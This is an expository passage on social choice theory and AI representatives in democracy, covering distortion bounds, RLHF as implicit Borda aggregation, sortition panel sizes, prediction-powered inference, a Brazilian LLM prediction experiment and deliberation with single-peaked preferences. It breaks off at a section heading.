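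Predicting everyone's full utilities helps more, but consistency still can't be better than m − 1 if robustness is to remain finite. The best possible trade-off gives a consistency of order λm and a robustness of order m³/λ, where the designer can set λ anywhere from 1 to m. The more a designer trusts the prediction, the lower the λ they would choose. The best rule therefore depends on how reliable the representatives are, which is the other way separability in design can fail.

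The designer could also toss a coin between the option predicted to be best and the winner under the best ranking rule. On average, this achieves at least half the welfare of the better of the two. The public might not accept a decision made this way.

These results also depend on the assumption that utilities can take any pattern. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues contrast them with a setting in which citizens and options are points in a space and citizens prefer closer options. In that setting, a prediction of the best option is enough to get the best possible trade-off.

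If the ballot and the rule affect each other this much, it makes sense to design them together. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) treat turning preferences into votes and turning votes into a decision as one problem. They ask how much information each voter has to send to keep distortion below some level d.

The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports that, with m options, the information needed to keep distortion to d is roughly proportional to m/d if voters follow fixed instructions and to m/d³ if the instructions can involve chance. Doubling the tolerated distortion halves the information needed in the first case and cuts it to an eighth in the second.

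### Aggregation hidden in training

An aggregation rule can also enter a system before anybody casts a ballot. Companies often train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. The standard method fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and assumes that people choose answer a over answer b with probability

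e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r is the score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when people actually disagree, these scores rank the options in the same order as a Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random and a model that can give any option any score.

If the 21 voters who elect A, B or C depending on the rule compared random pairs of candidates, B would win 70% of its comparisons, C 60%, A 38% and D 32%. A reward model trained on their answers would rank B first, even though C beats B by 11 votes to 10. The engineers would have chosen a voting rule, though they might think they had only learned what people want.

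Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on all users' comparisons of responses teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but some miss information they need to pay for university. A rule that added up users' utilities would have favoured mentioning the grant.

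The scores rank options by average utility if individual differences are the same kind of random noise for every option. But no fixed method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda count tends to give less weight to very strong preferences. That hurts the low-income students, but it could protect the public from a minority with extreme and dangerous preferences.

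To remedy this, they propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested the method on a dataset in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. Their method detected the disagreement without data on who had used which standard. Judging answers by the low end of their range reduced the rate to 13%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary prompts.

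Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model as a model of a "mythical user", and ask how much average utility real users lose when a chatbot serves that user. They assume that a person with utilities between 0 and 1 is more likely to choose an answer the more they prefer it, and a parameter β measures how reliably choices follow preferences. With β = 5, for example, somebody would choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

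(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. That is about 2.5 for β = 5. The loss arises because a small minority may care a great deal about one option while everyone else slightly prefers the others. The two effects can cancel, so that every pair of options splits the public evenly and the comparisons contain no hint of which option is best.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lower limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. When β is large, the distortion of RLHF is between roughly β and β² if there is no limit on how far training can move a model from its original version. Developers usually set such a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded for a given β, depending on how developers choose the pairs that people compare. That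 choice can also affect which option wins.

The same problem arises for AI representatives whenever their models pool data from several people. If a city trains one model per neighbourhood in the standard way, each model already aggregates its residents' preferences by something like a Borda count. Taking a majority vote among the models then aggregates them again under a different rule. Modelling every citizen separately avoids the first aggregation, but few people answer enough questions to train a model on their answers alone.

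*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reduces the problem by giving different answers to different groups, which may overlap. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 under Nash learning. When the members of a group share a favourite, the distortion for that group approaches 1. This works for coffee because people can drink different ones. A city choosing one bus route still has to decide whose preferences prevail, although models of this kind might represent groups more accurately before the vote.

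### When the choice of rule matters

Nunley simulated how the quality of representation affects the importance of the aggregation rule. His representatives are elected candidates, not AI models. Each simulated society has 25 laws that apply to everyone and 100 citizens with 25 fixed traits each. A citizen's welfare depends on the laws, the traits and their interactions, so a change that helps one person can hurt another. The more interactions there are, the more "rugged" the problem is, meaning there are more sets of laws that no small change can improve.

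In the direct version, citizens vote in each round on how to set two randomly chosen laws. Adding up everyone's utilities gave the highest average welfare with few interactions, and the Borda count did best across a wide middle range. With the most interactions, the best rule was often STAR voting, which adds up scores and then holds a head-to-head vote between the top two options.

This limits the formal argument for separation, which shows that adding expected utilities is best for a single decision. Over many rounds, always choosing the option that is best immediately can leave a society stuck with mediocre laws, which is probably why other rules sometimes did better.

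In the representative version, five randomly chosen citizens stand as candidates. Each proposes a change to four laws, either to benefit the citizens most similar to them or to benefit themselves. Voters judge candidates by their proposals, by their similarity to the voter, or by both. Adding up utilities was the best or nearly the best rule in most settings. Plurality was the best when voters chose purely by similarity and candidates were not wholly selfish.

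The rules performed most like they did under direct voting when candidates served their constituents and voters judged proposals. When candidates served only themselves, the ranking of the rules became erratic. When candidates served only themselves and voters judged them only by similarity, the choice of rule made little systematic difference.

Poor representation also lowered welfare directly. In one setting of moderate complexity, average welfare under the best rule fell from 3.45 to 2.04 when candidates were selfish, and to 1.88 when voters judged by similarity. A society with bad representatives would therefore gain more from improving them than from changing the rule. There is more reason to choose the rule carefully when representatives are good. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, because a system with one model per citizen would not reduce everyone's preferences to five candidates.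 The simulated voters are also always sincere, and the effects of the laws are random.

### Announcing the rules in advance

Defenders of separation have a good reply to many of these cases. A city could announce a short list of rules before anyone builds the representatives. If the list contains plurality, the Borda count and pairwise majority, accurate rankings are enough for all three, and the engineers don't need to know which one the city will use. If the list also included approval voting or score voting, rankings would not be enough.

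The definition from Jarrett and colleagues already allows such a list of rules, because it refers to a class of mechanisms. Announcing the list restores much of the modularity that made separation attractive, because engineers can work to a published specification while the public debates the rules on the list.

The representatives could also report probabilities instead of votes. In the opening example, each would report a 60% chance that its citizen prefers A. Software for majority rule would turn this into a vote for A, and software for a proportional rule would count it as 0.6 of a vote for A and 0.4 for B. That solves the problem if 60 citizens prefer A and 40 prefer B. But separate reports don't show whether the citizens' preferences are correlated. If one unknown fact decided whether they all preferred A or all preferred B, dividing the seats six to four would certainly be wrong. The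 specification would therefore also have to include a way for the representatives to report correlated uncertainty.

Engineers with imperfect models must still decide which errors to avoid. If the list includes both majority rule and a proportional rule, and each representative casts a single vote, neither the most likely vote nor a random vote is best under both rules. Scoring representatives by their worst result across the list would favour a compromise, which might be second best under the rule the city eventually uses. A shorter list or better models would reduce this problem. To measure the remaining error, an auditor could run every rule on the list twice for a test group, once with the citizens' own ballots and once with their representatives' ballots, and publish the difference for each rule.

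## The case for a representative sample of citizens

An auditor who compares the representatives' ballots with the citizens' own has to collect real ballots from a test group. If that group is a random sample of the population, the city could count those ballots and do without the representatives. Supporters of this approach want population accuracy and care about individual accuracy only as a means to it. They argue that a few hundred or a few thousand randomly chosen people are enough.

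### Bias and sample size

Statisticians often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. It equals the square of the bias (the average error) plus the variance (how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next). Suppose half the population supports a proposal. A random sample of n people has no bias, and the variance of its estimate is 0.25/n. A count of AI representatives for the whole population has no sampling variance, but including everyone does not reduce its bias. If the count overstates support by 5 percentage points, its mean squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. A random sample of 100 people has the same mean squared error, since 0.25/100 = 0.0025.

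| Bias of the population-wide count | Random sample with the same mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 people |
| 2.5 points | 400 people |
| 1 point | 2,500 people |
| 0.5 points | 10,000 people |

To beat a random poll of 1,000 people, the count would need a bias below about 1.6 points.

The two methods can have the same mean squared error and still make different mistakes. If true support is 53% and the representatives understate it by 5 points, the proposal is certain to lose. In a random sample of 100, opponents would outnumber supporters only about a quarter of the time. If true support is 60%, the biased count always gets the right result, while the sample occasionally gets it wrong. A constant bias also favours the same side in every vote, while sampling error can favour either side each time a new sample is drawn.

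The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 how a huge data set can be less informative than a small random sample. When an average covers only part of a population, its error is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where f is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero. Without it, even a small correlation can do a lot of damage.

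Suppose a city of a million people is evenly split on a proposal, and half its residents have AI representatives that never make a mistake. If 52.5% of supporters have one but only 47.5% of opponents do, ρ is 0.05 and the representatives report 52.5% support. The result from these half a million representatives is about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. In a country of 100 million with the same percentages, the result from 50 million representatives would be no more accurate.

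Meng's formula also applies to samples of people who choose whether to take part. If the city sends out random invitations and 6% of supporters accept but only 5% of opponents, supporters will make up 54.5% of the volunteers. That bias is nearly as large as the one in the first example. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often try to correct for this by choosing volunteers to fill demographic quotas, as *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) describes. Quotas can only balance characteristics that the organisers measure, so a panel with the right mix of ages might still have the wrong mix of opinions.

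### Sampling issues as well as people

Governments decide too many issues to poll citizens on each one. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) therefore samples issues as well as people. The procedure draws an issue at random, with important issues more likely to come up, then draws a person and records how that person ranks the options. Once it has enough answers, it must choose a position on every issue, including those it never drew.

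The procedure chooses from a restricted set of outcomes, such as combinations of compatible building projects, so an answer about one issue can affect the decision on another. For example, if the city must choose between two party programmes, an answer about buses helps the procedure choose between them, and so affects what the city does about schools.

For yes-or-no issues, Qiu measures a programme by how often it agrees with a random person on a random issue. With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted programme's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population, as long as the number of answers is at least

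(c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the permitted set is. The VC dimension is the largest number of issues on which the permitted programmes include every possible combination of yes and no. If the city can decide 100 issues in any combination, d is 100. If it must choose one of eight party programmes, d is at most 3, because four issues have 16 combinations. The formula doesn't include the size of the population.

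Under Qiu's version of majority voting, the programme that agrees with the most sampled answers wins. Its agreement with the population is at most 2ε below the best permitted programme's, because agreement measured on the sample may be up to ε too high for the winner and up to ε too low for the best programme.

By a standard inequality, about 3,200 answers are enough to estimate the agreement of all eight programmes to within 3 points with 95% confidence, and about 5,900 are enough for 1,000 programmes. A longer list needs more answers because it is more likely to include a programme that happens to fit the sample better than the population. These figures assume independent answers, so 100 people who each answered 32 questions would provide less information than 3,200 people who each answered one.

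Sampling doesn't get around Arrow's theorem. Qiu proves a version of it for issues with at least three options when every combination of rankings is permitted. It shows that no sampling procedure can satisfy three conditions together with a probability that approaches certainty as the sample grows. Two are forms of Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions. The third, called convergence, requires the procedure to settle on one order of any two options unless the population is evenly split between them.

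The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs whose members all hold the same opinions. Each bloc acts as one voter in Arrow's theorem. Because the procedure converges, it behaves like an ordinary voting rule once the sample is large enough. Non-dictatorship holds automatically because the procedure does not take into account who gave which answer.

Restricting the outcomes sometimes helps. Suppose we draw an arrow from x to y if every permitted programme that ranks y above x would still be permitted if x and y swapped places. Qiu proves that if the arrows on any issue form a loop of three or more options, no procedure can satisfy versions of the three conditions adapted to restricted outcomes. Without such a loop, at least some sets of permitted outcomes allow a procedure that satisfies all three. Qiu's example is a jury that refuses to punish a small burglary more harshly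 than a large one. The jury can always switch to a more lenient sentence for the small burglary, but not always to a harsher one, so the arrows run from lenient sentences to harsher ones and can't form a loop.

### How many people a panel needs

Under sortition, a panel of randomly selected citizens make the decision themselves, usually after discussing it. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, ask how much worse such a panel's decision could be than the best one for the whole population. They treat citizens and options as points in a space, where the distance from a citizen to an option measures how bad the option is for that citizen. An option's social cost is its total distance from all n citizens. A panel of k citizens chooses the option with the lowest total distance from its own members.

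The distortion of a selection method is again a worst-case ratio, this time of the expected social cost of the panel's choice to the lowest possible social cost. Here the panel knows its members' preferences in full, so any loss comes from leaving everyone else out.

If organisers pick a small panel by a method that involves no chance, the distortion can be almost 5. Any lottery that gives each of the n citizens the same chance, k/n, of joining a panel of k has a distortion of at most 3 − 2k/n, however many options there are. With equal chances, panel members are on average no further from the best option than other citizens are. This limits how bad an option they could prefer to the best one.

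The guarantee becomes much stronger if every possible panel is equally likely. With m options, a panel with on the order of (1/ε²) × ln(m/ε) members then has a distortion of at most 1 + ε, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no selection method can do much better. As in Qiu's bound, the required panel size does not depend on the population size.

The constants in their proof are large, however. With ten options, a panel needs nearly 12,000 members to guarantee an expected cost within 10% of the minimum, and a panel of 93 guarantees only that the expected cost is at most twice the minimum. With 1,000 options, the 10% guarantee requires about 17,700 members. These are worst-case figures, and the distortion fell quickly towards 1 when the researchers simulated panels of up to 40 people with Austrian and American survey data. But they estimated the distance between people from characteristics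 such as sex and education, and used people from the surveys as the options, so the simulations provide little evidence about real political disagreements.

Some panels can also be very bad even when the average is low. If 60% of citizens prefer A and 40% prefer B, about 1.7% of random panels of 100 will have a majority for B. A method called Fair Greedy Capture reduces this risk by repeatedly finding a cluster of about n/k similar citizens, choosing one of them at random and setting the others aside. Everybody still has the same chance of selection. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, for panels of at least three people, no panel chosen this way has a distortion above 127. This guarantee is weak, but under simple random selection the worst panel's distortion grows with the population.

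Fair Greedy Capture requires data on how similar citizens are. AI representatives could supply it, because their predictions would show which citizens tend to want the same things. Prediction errors would make the panel less balanced, but the AI representatives would not cast any votes.

Brustle and colleagues study how large a panel must be for other kinds of decision. They call a panel ε-representative if the distribution of some feature among its members is within ε of the distribution in the population. They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of a city's residents want to spend €100 per person on a new park and half want to spend nothing, but the panel splits 60 to 40. To match the population, 10% of the panel would have to change their preferred amount by €100, so the distance is €10.

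A panel that can divide a budget among m projects in any proportions needs on the order of (m/ε²) × log(1/ε) members to keep the expected extra cost to the population below ε. This assumes that a small change in the budget makes only a small difference to each citizen. Because there are infinitely many ways to divide a budget, the required size grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects, rather than with the logarithm of the number of options as in the earlier model. A similar bound applies to fairness. If no group of panel members could do better by taking its share of the budget and spending it separately, the same is very likely to be approximately true of groups in the population.

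If the cost of the panel's decision to its own members is up to τ above that of their best option, the expected cost to the population is at most τ + ε above its minimum. The loss from the panel's decision procedure (τ) and the loss from sampling (ε) add up. This comes close to separability in design, because organisers can use the same lottery whatever rule the panel follows. They need to know the type of decision only to work out how many people to select.

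### What AI added to a sample in Brazil

The experiment on Brazil's 2022 election that Gudiño-Rosero includes in his thesis first appeared in a 2024 paper by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. The data contain 8,719 choices that 267 participants made between pairs of proposals, or about 33 each. The 67 proposals form 2,211 possible pairs, so each pair received fewer than four choices on average.

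In the main test of individual accuracy, the researchers trained each model on half of the participants and had it predict the choices of the other half. For these new participants, the model saw only demographic details and political orientation. Two people with the same details would therefore get the same predictions, so these models represent groups more than individuals. Random guessing would be right half the time.

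| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 76.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 69.3% |
| BERT, an older and smaller model | 50.8% |

The researchers also tested LLaMA-3 8B and Gemma 7B. All of these models are now old, and newer ones might do better. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models predicted people's choices better than a rule that assumes people always choose proposals from their own side's candidate. When both proposals came from the same candidate, where that rule can't make a prediction, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time. But some models changed their answers in more than 30% of cases when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

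All six newer models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. This was true even though the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group for these comparisons. Mistral, Falcon and Gemma were slightly more accurate for younger people. LLaMA-2, Mistral and Falcon predicted women's choices better than men's, while LLaMA-3 and Gemma predicted men's better.

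In his thesis, Gudiño-Rosero cautions that estimates for the whole group can improve while accuracy remains uneven across citizens, and argues that one should always ask for whom a representative is accurate. Uneven accuracy can also distort the total. Suppose 50 liberals all support a proposal and 50 conservatives all oppose it. If the representatives vote correctly for 80% of the liberals and 64% of the conservatives, they cast 40 + 18 = 58 votes in favour, although only 50 citizens support the proposal. A random sample of 39 people would have about the same mean squared error.

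To test population accuracy, the researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They compared win rates in a sample with those among all 267 participants, using R², the square of the correlation between the two. A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30%. The researchers then trained a model on those 13 people and used it to predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants, about 51 people. Adding these predictions raised R² to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the improvement was only 7 to 10 percentage points. Predicting further choices by people who had already answered some questions helped even more than predicting the choices of new people.

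Going from 30% to 75% is a big improvement, but the starting point was only 13 people. In a separate check, two samples of 53 real participants had an R² of 72% with each other, and each should match the full group more closely than that. So asking the extra 51 people for their own choices would probably have worked at least as well as predicting them, though it would have cost more.

The "population" in this experiment is the 267 volunteers, and Gudiño and colleagues say they are not estimating the preferences of Brazilians in general. Some errors also don't lower R². If a model doubled every proposal's distance from 50%, turning 55% into 60% and 45% into 40%, R² would still be 100%, which the paper takes to mean that the win rates are identical. The difference would matter to a city deciding whether a proposal has 60% support.

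### Using a sample to correct the predictions

A city could also use AI representatives and a random sample together. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this called prediction-powered inference. It uses the sample to measure the average error of the predictions, then removes that error from the population-wide count:

corrected estimate = average prediction for everybody + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

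Suppose AI representatives answer for a million residents, and 56% of their answers support a bus lane. The city asks 1,000 of those residents, chosen at random, for their own answers, and 800 agree with their representatives. Another 130 oppose the lane although their representatives supported it, and 70 support it although their representatives opposed it. The average difference is (70 − 130)/1,000, or −6 points, so the corrected estimate is 50%. Its margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 points for the 1,000 residents' answers alone. Without the AI representatives, the city would need to ask about 1,270 residents to get the same precision.

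The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the representatives are poor, provided the sample is random and the people in it answer. But how much the representatives help depends on their individual accuracy. On an evenly split question, representatives that are right 95% of the time, with no bias, make a sample of 1,000 people as precise as a sample of about 5,000 without them. Representatives that are right 75% of the time, which is close to the best result in Brazil, add nothing if they report only yes or no. If they instead report probabilities, and each is 75% sure of its answer, the sample of 1,000 is as precise as one of about 1,330.

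The correction is simple for rules that add up something from each ballot. The city can correct each option's total under plurality, approval voting, the Borda count or score voting, and the result of each head-to-head vote under pairwise majority. If two corrected totals are closer than the margin of error, the city still can't be sure which option should win, and would need a larger sample or a full vote.

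Proportional rules are harder because they depend on which options the same people support. In the earlier committee example, 66 voters approved a, b and c, and 33 other voters approved d. If the 33 had instead been among the 66, each candidate's total would not have changed, but electing a, b and c would have given d's supporters three members they approved of instead of none. The city can't distinguish these two cases from corrected totals. It could run the proportional rule on the sample's ballots alone, but then the predictions would not improve the result.

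Prediction-powered inference also does not change any individual representative. In the bus lane example, 20% of residents would still have a representative that voted against their wishes, even though the total is right.

### What a sample can't provide

A citizen outside the sample has no say in the decision it makes. If a city of a million people selected ten panels of 1,000 people each year, only about 39% of residents would serve at least once in 50 years. Hidalgo's system, by contrast, lets all users correct their own AI representative and see how it votes. An accurate estimate of public opinion is not a substitute for taking part for people who think the right to do so matters in itself.

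Random samples can also represent small minorities poorly. A random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. It would include about ten people from a group that makes up 1%, and the margin of error for that group's opinion would be around 31 points. Organisers can select more people from a group and give each of them less weight in the total, but only if they know who belongs to it. With AI representatives, everybody would be included, though the Brazilian results suggest that the representatives may be less accurate for some groups. Checking this requires asking enough members of each group.

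The strongest practical argument for AI representatives may be the number of decisions to be made. Schneier and Sanders imagine ballots with hundreds of items, and a new random sample for each item would be expensive. Qiu's approach of sampling pairs of people and issues suggests a cheaper alternative. If a city of a million people asked every resident one random question a year, it could collect 1,000 answers on each of 1,000 decisions. This would work only if most people replied, and they would have little time to study the issue. It also wouldn't help with urgent decisions, on which an AI representative could vote immediately.

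Supporters of sortition reply that an equal chance of selection is a form of political equality. Caragiannis and colleagues call a selection method fair if everybody has the same chance of serving, and Brustle and colleagues count an equal chance of participation as one of the two main aims of sortition. Nobody can improve their chances by being richer, better known or more interested in politics. AI representatives give everybody a vote, but people whose representatives are less accurate have less influence over the result.

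Giving every citizen an equal chance of selection is not enough, since choosing one citizen at random to decide everything would also do that. Caragiannis and colleagues give the example of a population split into two equally sized groups, where a coin toss decides which group forms the entire panel. Everyone has a 50% chance of serving, yet the panel never represents both groups. A fair lottery also has to produce a panel that is large and varied enough. In practice, people can decline, so only their chances of being invited are equal.

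## The case for deliberation among citizens

A random sample can accurately show what people think today, but many of them may have thought very little about the issue. Somebody who has never considered a bus lane will still answer a pollster's question about one. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider an issue. In such a poll, 130 to 350 randomly chosen people answer questions about a policy, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policy in groups over a weekend, and then answer the same questions again (List 2017, *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*). Brustle and colleagues credit Fishkin with a similar standard for citizens' assemblies, that an assembly's decision should be close to what the whole population would decide if everybody deliberated.

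Let P be the profile of citizens' current preferences and P′ the profile after they have deliberated. If AI representatives predict current preferences perfectly, the aggregation rule F produces F(P), but supporters of deliberation want F(P′). A larger sample or a more accurate model of P would not close the gap between these outcomes.

### Preferences that form during discussion

List defines deliberation as a procedure designed to promote substantive, balanced and civil discussion, usually before a collective decision. He favours a mixed model, in which people talk and then vote. Some theorists hoped that rational discussion would lead to unanimity and make voting unnecessary, but List thinks this is unrealistic. In the mixed model, deliberation changes the inputs to the aggregation rule but does not replace the rule.

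A defender of AI representatives could reply that P′ is already implicit in what people want today. Someone who has always preferred a clean environment might switch from supporting coal to supporting nuclear power after learning how each affects the environment. A system that knew this basic preference and the relevant facts could work out the new ranking without any discussion. Classical rational choice theory explains every change of mind as the result of new information, which changes people's beliefs but not their basic preferences.

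List describes other kinds of change that do not fit this account. People may discover that two of their views contradict each other and have to decide which to give up. They may start to care about something they had never considered, such as how a policy affects strangers, when they had judged it only by its effect on their own budget. Discussion is also a social situation, in which they come to relate to the other participants. In these cases, there may be no earlier preference for a representative to find. The citizen makes up their mind during the discussion, and might have decided differently in another group. This is the strongest reason to think that nobody can collect preferences first and count them later.

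List also proved a theorem about functions that turn P into P′. Suppose such a function has five properties:

- It accepts every combination of starting rankings.
- It gives everybody a consistent ranking at the end.
- It leaves a group that already agrees in agreement.
- Each person's own starting ranking sometimes affects where that person ends up.
- A person's final preference between x and y depends only on how everybody compared x and y at the start.

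With more than two options, the only function with all five properties is the one under which nobody changes their mind, so any discussion that changes minds must lack at least one of them. List thinks the last property is probably too restrictive, because what people learn about a third option can affect how they compare the other two. He also considers that the result may depend on people's information and reasons as well as their starting rankings. If so, no system could work out P′ from ballots alone.

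### Riker's argument that outcomes are arbitrary

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that voting cannot reveal a will of the people. He relied on Arrow's theorem and on majority cycles, in which the order of the votes can decide the winner. People can also manipulate votes without anyone noticing, so Riker held that even unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones" (quoted by a critic on Econlib).

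Riker also thought that clever politicians could break up a winning coalition by raising a new issue that divides its members. *Can Populism Be Defended* discusses this tactic under his term "heresthetic". He concluded that democracy is valuable, at most, for letting voters change those in power without violence. Perfect AI representatives would not solve the problems he raised, because his argument applies even when everyone's true preferences are known.

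One response is that Riker exaggerated the danger. Gerry Mackie argues in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles and manipulation are not frequent or harmful enough to be a serious concern, and that they can be remedied. He also rejects Riker's claim that this kind of manipulation caused the American Civil War.

Supporters of deliberation concede more to Riker, accepting that some combinations of preferences produce cycles, but they argue that discussion makes those combinations less likely. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argues that discussion tends to make preferences "single-peaked", which prevents cycles. He adds that a deliberating group may be able to vary its decision rule to suit the issue. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, conclude that the impossibility theorems show that democracy needs deliberation, not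 that democracy is impossible.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

Preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the options on a single line for everybody, so that each person likes options less the further they are in either direction from that person's favourite. Suppose a city could spend €0, €50 or €100 per resident on a park. With the amounts arranged from smallest to largest, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked, and the other two put €50 last.

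The condition rules out the cycle among A, B and C described earlier. In that example, each option comes last on one of the three ballots. Whichever option goes in the middle of the line, one voter ranks it last, so no line fits all three voters.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Suppose the city adds €25 and €75 to the list, and five voters have these favourites:

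| Voter | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite amount | €0 | €25 | €50 | €100 | €100 |

Carla is the median voter, with two people on each side of her, and her favourite amount is €50. If the alternative is smaller, such as €25, Carla prefers €50, and so do Dan and Eva, because €50 is closer than €25 to their favourites and on the same side of them. So €50 gets at least three of the five votes. If the alternative is larger, Ana, Ben and Carla prefer €50 for the same reason. The proof works for any odd number of voters, because the median voter and everybody on one side always make up a majority.

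List notes that if a rule only has to handle single-peaked preferences, pairwise majority satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. The choice of rule still matters. In this example, plurality would choose €100, with two votes, although three of the five voters prefer €50 to €100.

Single-peakedness also makes representation easier if the city uses the median, because each AI representative then needs to report only its citizen's favourite amount. If Eva's representative reported €75 instead of €100, the result would still be €50. A mistake about Carla's favourite would change the result, but a mistake about anyone else would matter only if it put their favourite on the other side of €50, such as reporting €25 for Eva. Engineers therefore have a simpler task when citizens agree on what they are arguing about.

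### How discussion could create a shared line

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) explain how people discussing energy might arrive at single-peaked preferences. They realise that the choice is mainly a trade-off between cost and the environment, then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. This puts the options in the order coal, gas, wind. Each person then decides how much the environment matters to them, picks a favourite, and ranks the other options by their distance from it. They may still disagree completely about the best option, but they agree about the nature of the choice, which List, Luskin and colleagues call "meta-agreement".

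People could also reach single-peaked rankings with less thought, by copying the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings are single-peaked, their followers' will be too.

A cycle becomes less likely as more people's rankings fit a single line, even if some don't. List and colleagues measure the largest share of people whose rankings fit one line. With three options and no ties, this share is always at least two thirds, because at least one option comes last on no more than a third of the ballots. With four options, it can be as low as one third. Data from Deliberative Polls give some support to the idea that discussion raises this share.

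Riker accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would prevent cycles, but he doubted that discussion would produce such a view except on "issues of minor importance".

Cycles might also be rare without any discussion. Theorists often calculate their probability by assuming that all rankings are equally likely, which makes cycles as likely as possible. List points out that even a small systematic departure from this assumption can make the probability fall towards zero as the electorate grows. With three options, making some of the six rankings slightly more common than others can be enough. This weakens both Riker's argument and the case for deliberation as the remedy. Mackie similarly argues that deliberation might not reduce the problems enough, and that other mechanisms might reduce them at least as well.

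### When discussion adds new disagreements

Discussion can also create a cycle. Suppose three voters are choosing among €0, €50 and €100 for the park. The third learns during the discussion that €50 would pay only for a park too small to be useful, and now thinks the city should build a proper park or none.

| | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | €0, €50, €100 | €0, €50, €100 |
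| Second voter | €50, €100, €0 | €50, €100, €0 |
| Third voter | €100, €50, €0 | €100, €0, €50 |

Before the discussion, €50 beats both alternatives. Afterwards, €0 beats €50, €50 beats €100 and €100 beats €0. The third voter is reasonable and better informed, but the group no longer has a majority winner.

List replies to this kind of objection that conditions weaker than single-peakedness also prevent cycles. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that cycles cannot occur if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last. If nobody ranked €50 first, for example, there would be no cycle even if some people ranked it last. But it is harder to explain why discussion would lead people to satisfy Sen's condition than why it might lead them to see the options along a line. The condition also fails in the park example, where each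 amount is ranked first on one ballot, second on another and last on the third.

Another objection is that discussion can polarise groups by making their members' views more extreme. List replies that this happens mainly in like-minded groups, while a random selection of citizens is usually mixed. Polarised preferences can also be single-peaked. If two voters want to spend €0, two want €100 and one wants €50, €50 wins every head-to-head vote. This avoids a cycle, although four of the five voters get a result far from what they wanted.

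In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) make the deeper objection that meta-agreement may be even harder to reach than agreement on a policy. To place policies on a shared line from productivity to fairness, people must agree that these are the values at stake, that more of one means less of the other, what both words mean, and how each policy affects both. Political disputes are often about these questions. Mandatory maternity leave, for example, can look egalitarian or deeply unequal, depending on what someone means by equality. Yet people can agree on a policy without agreeing on how to think about it, as feminists and liberals with very different ideas of equality did when they supported the same gender quotas.

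Ottonelli and Porello also worry that placing views on a single dimension turns people who merely think differently into opponents at two ends of a scale, and makes anyone who does not fit seem irrational. Some defenders of meta-agreement reply that the shared dimension can be provisional and open to challenge. Ottonelli and Porello answer that pluralism requires different ways of seeing an issue to exist at the same time, not just one after another.

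This objection does not affect Black's result, which depends only on people's rankings. Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion could lead to single-peaked rankings even if people had different reasons for them. Their argument is more of a warning that a facilitator who steers everybody towards one dimension could prevent cycles by suppressing legitimate disagreement.

### Counting reasons as well as votes

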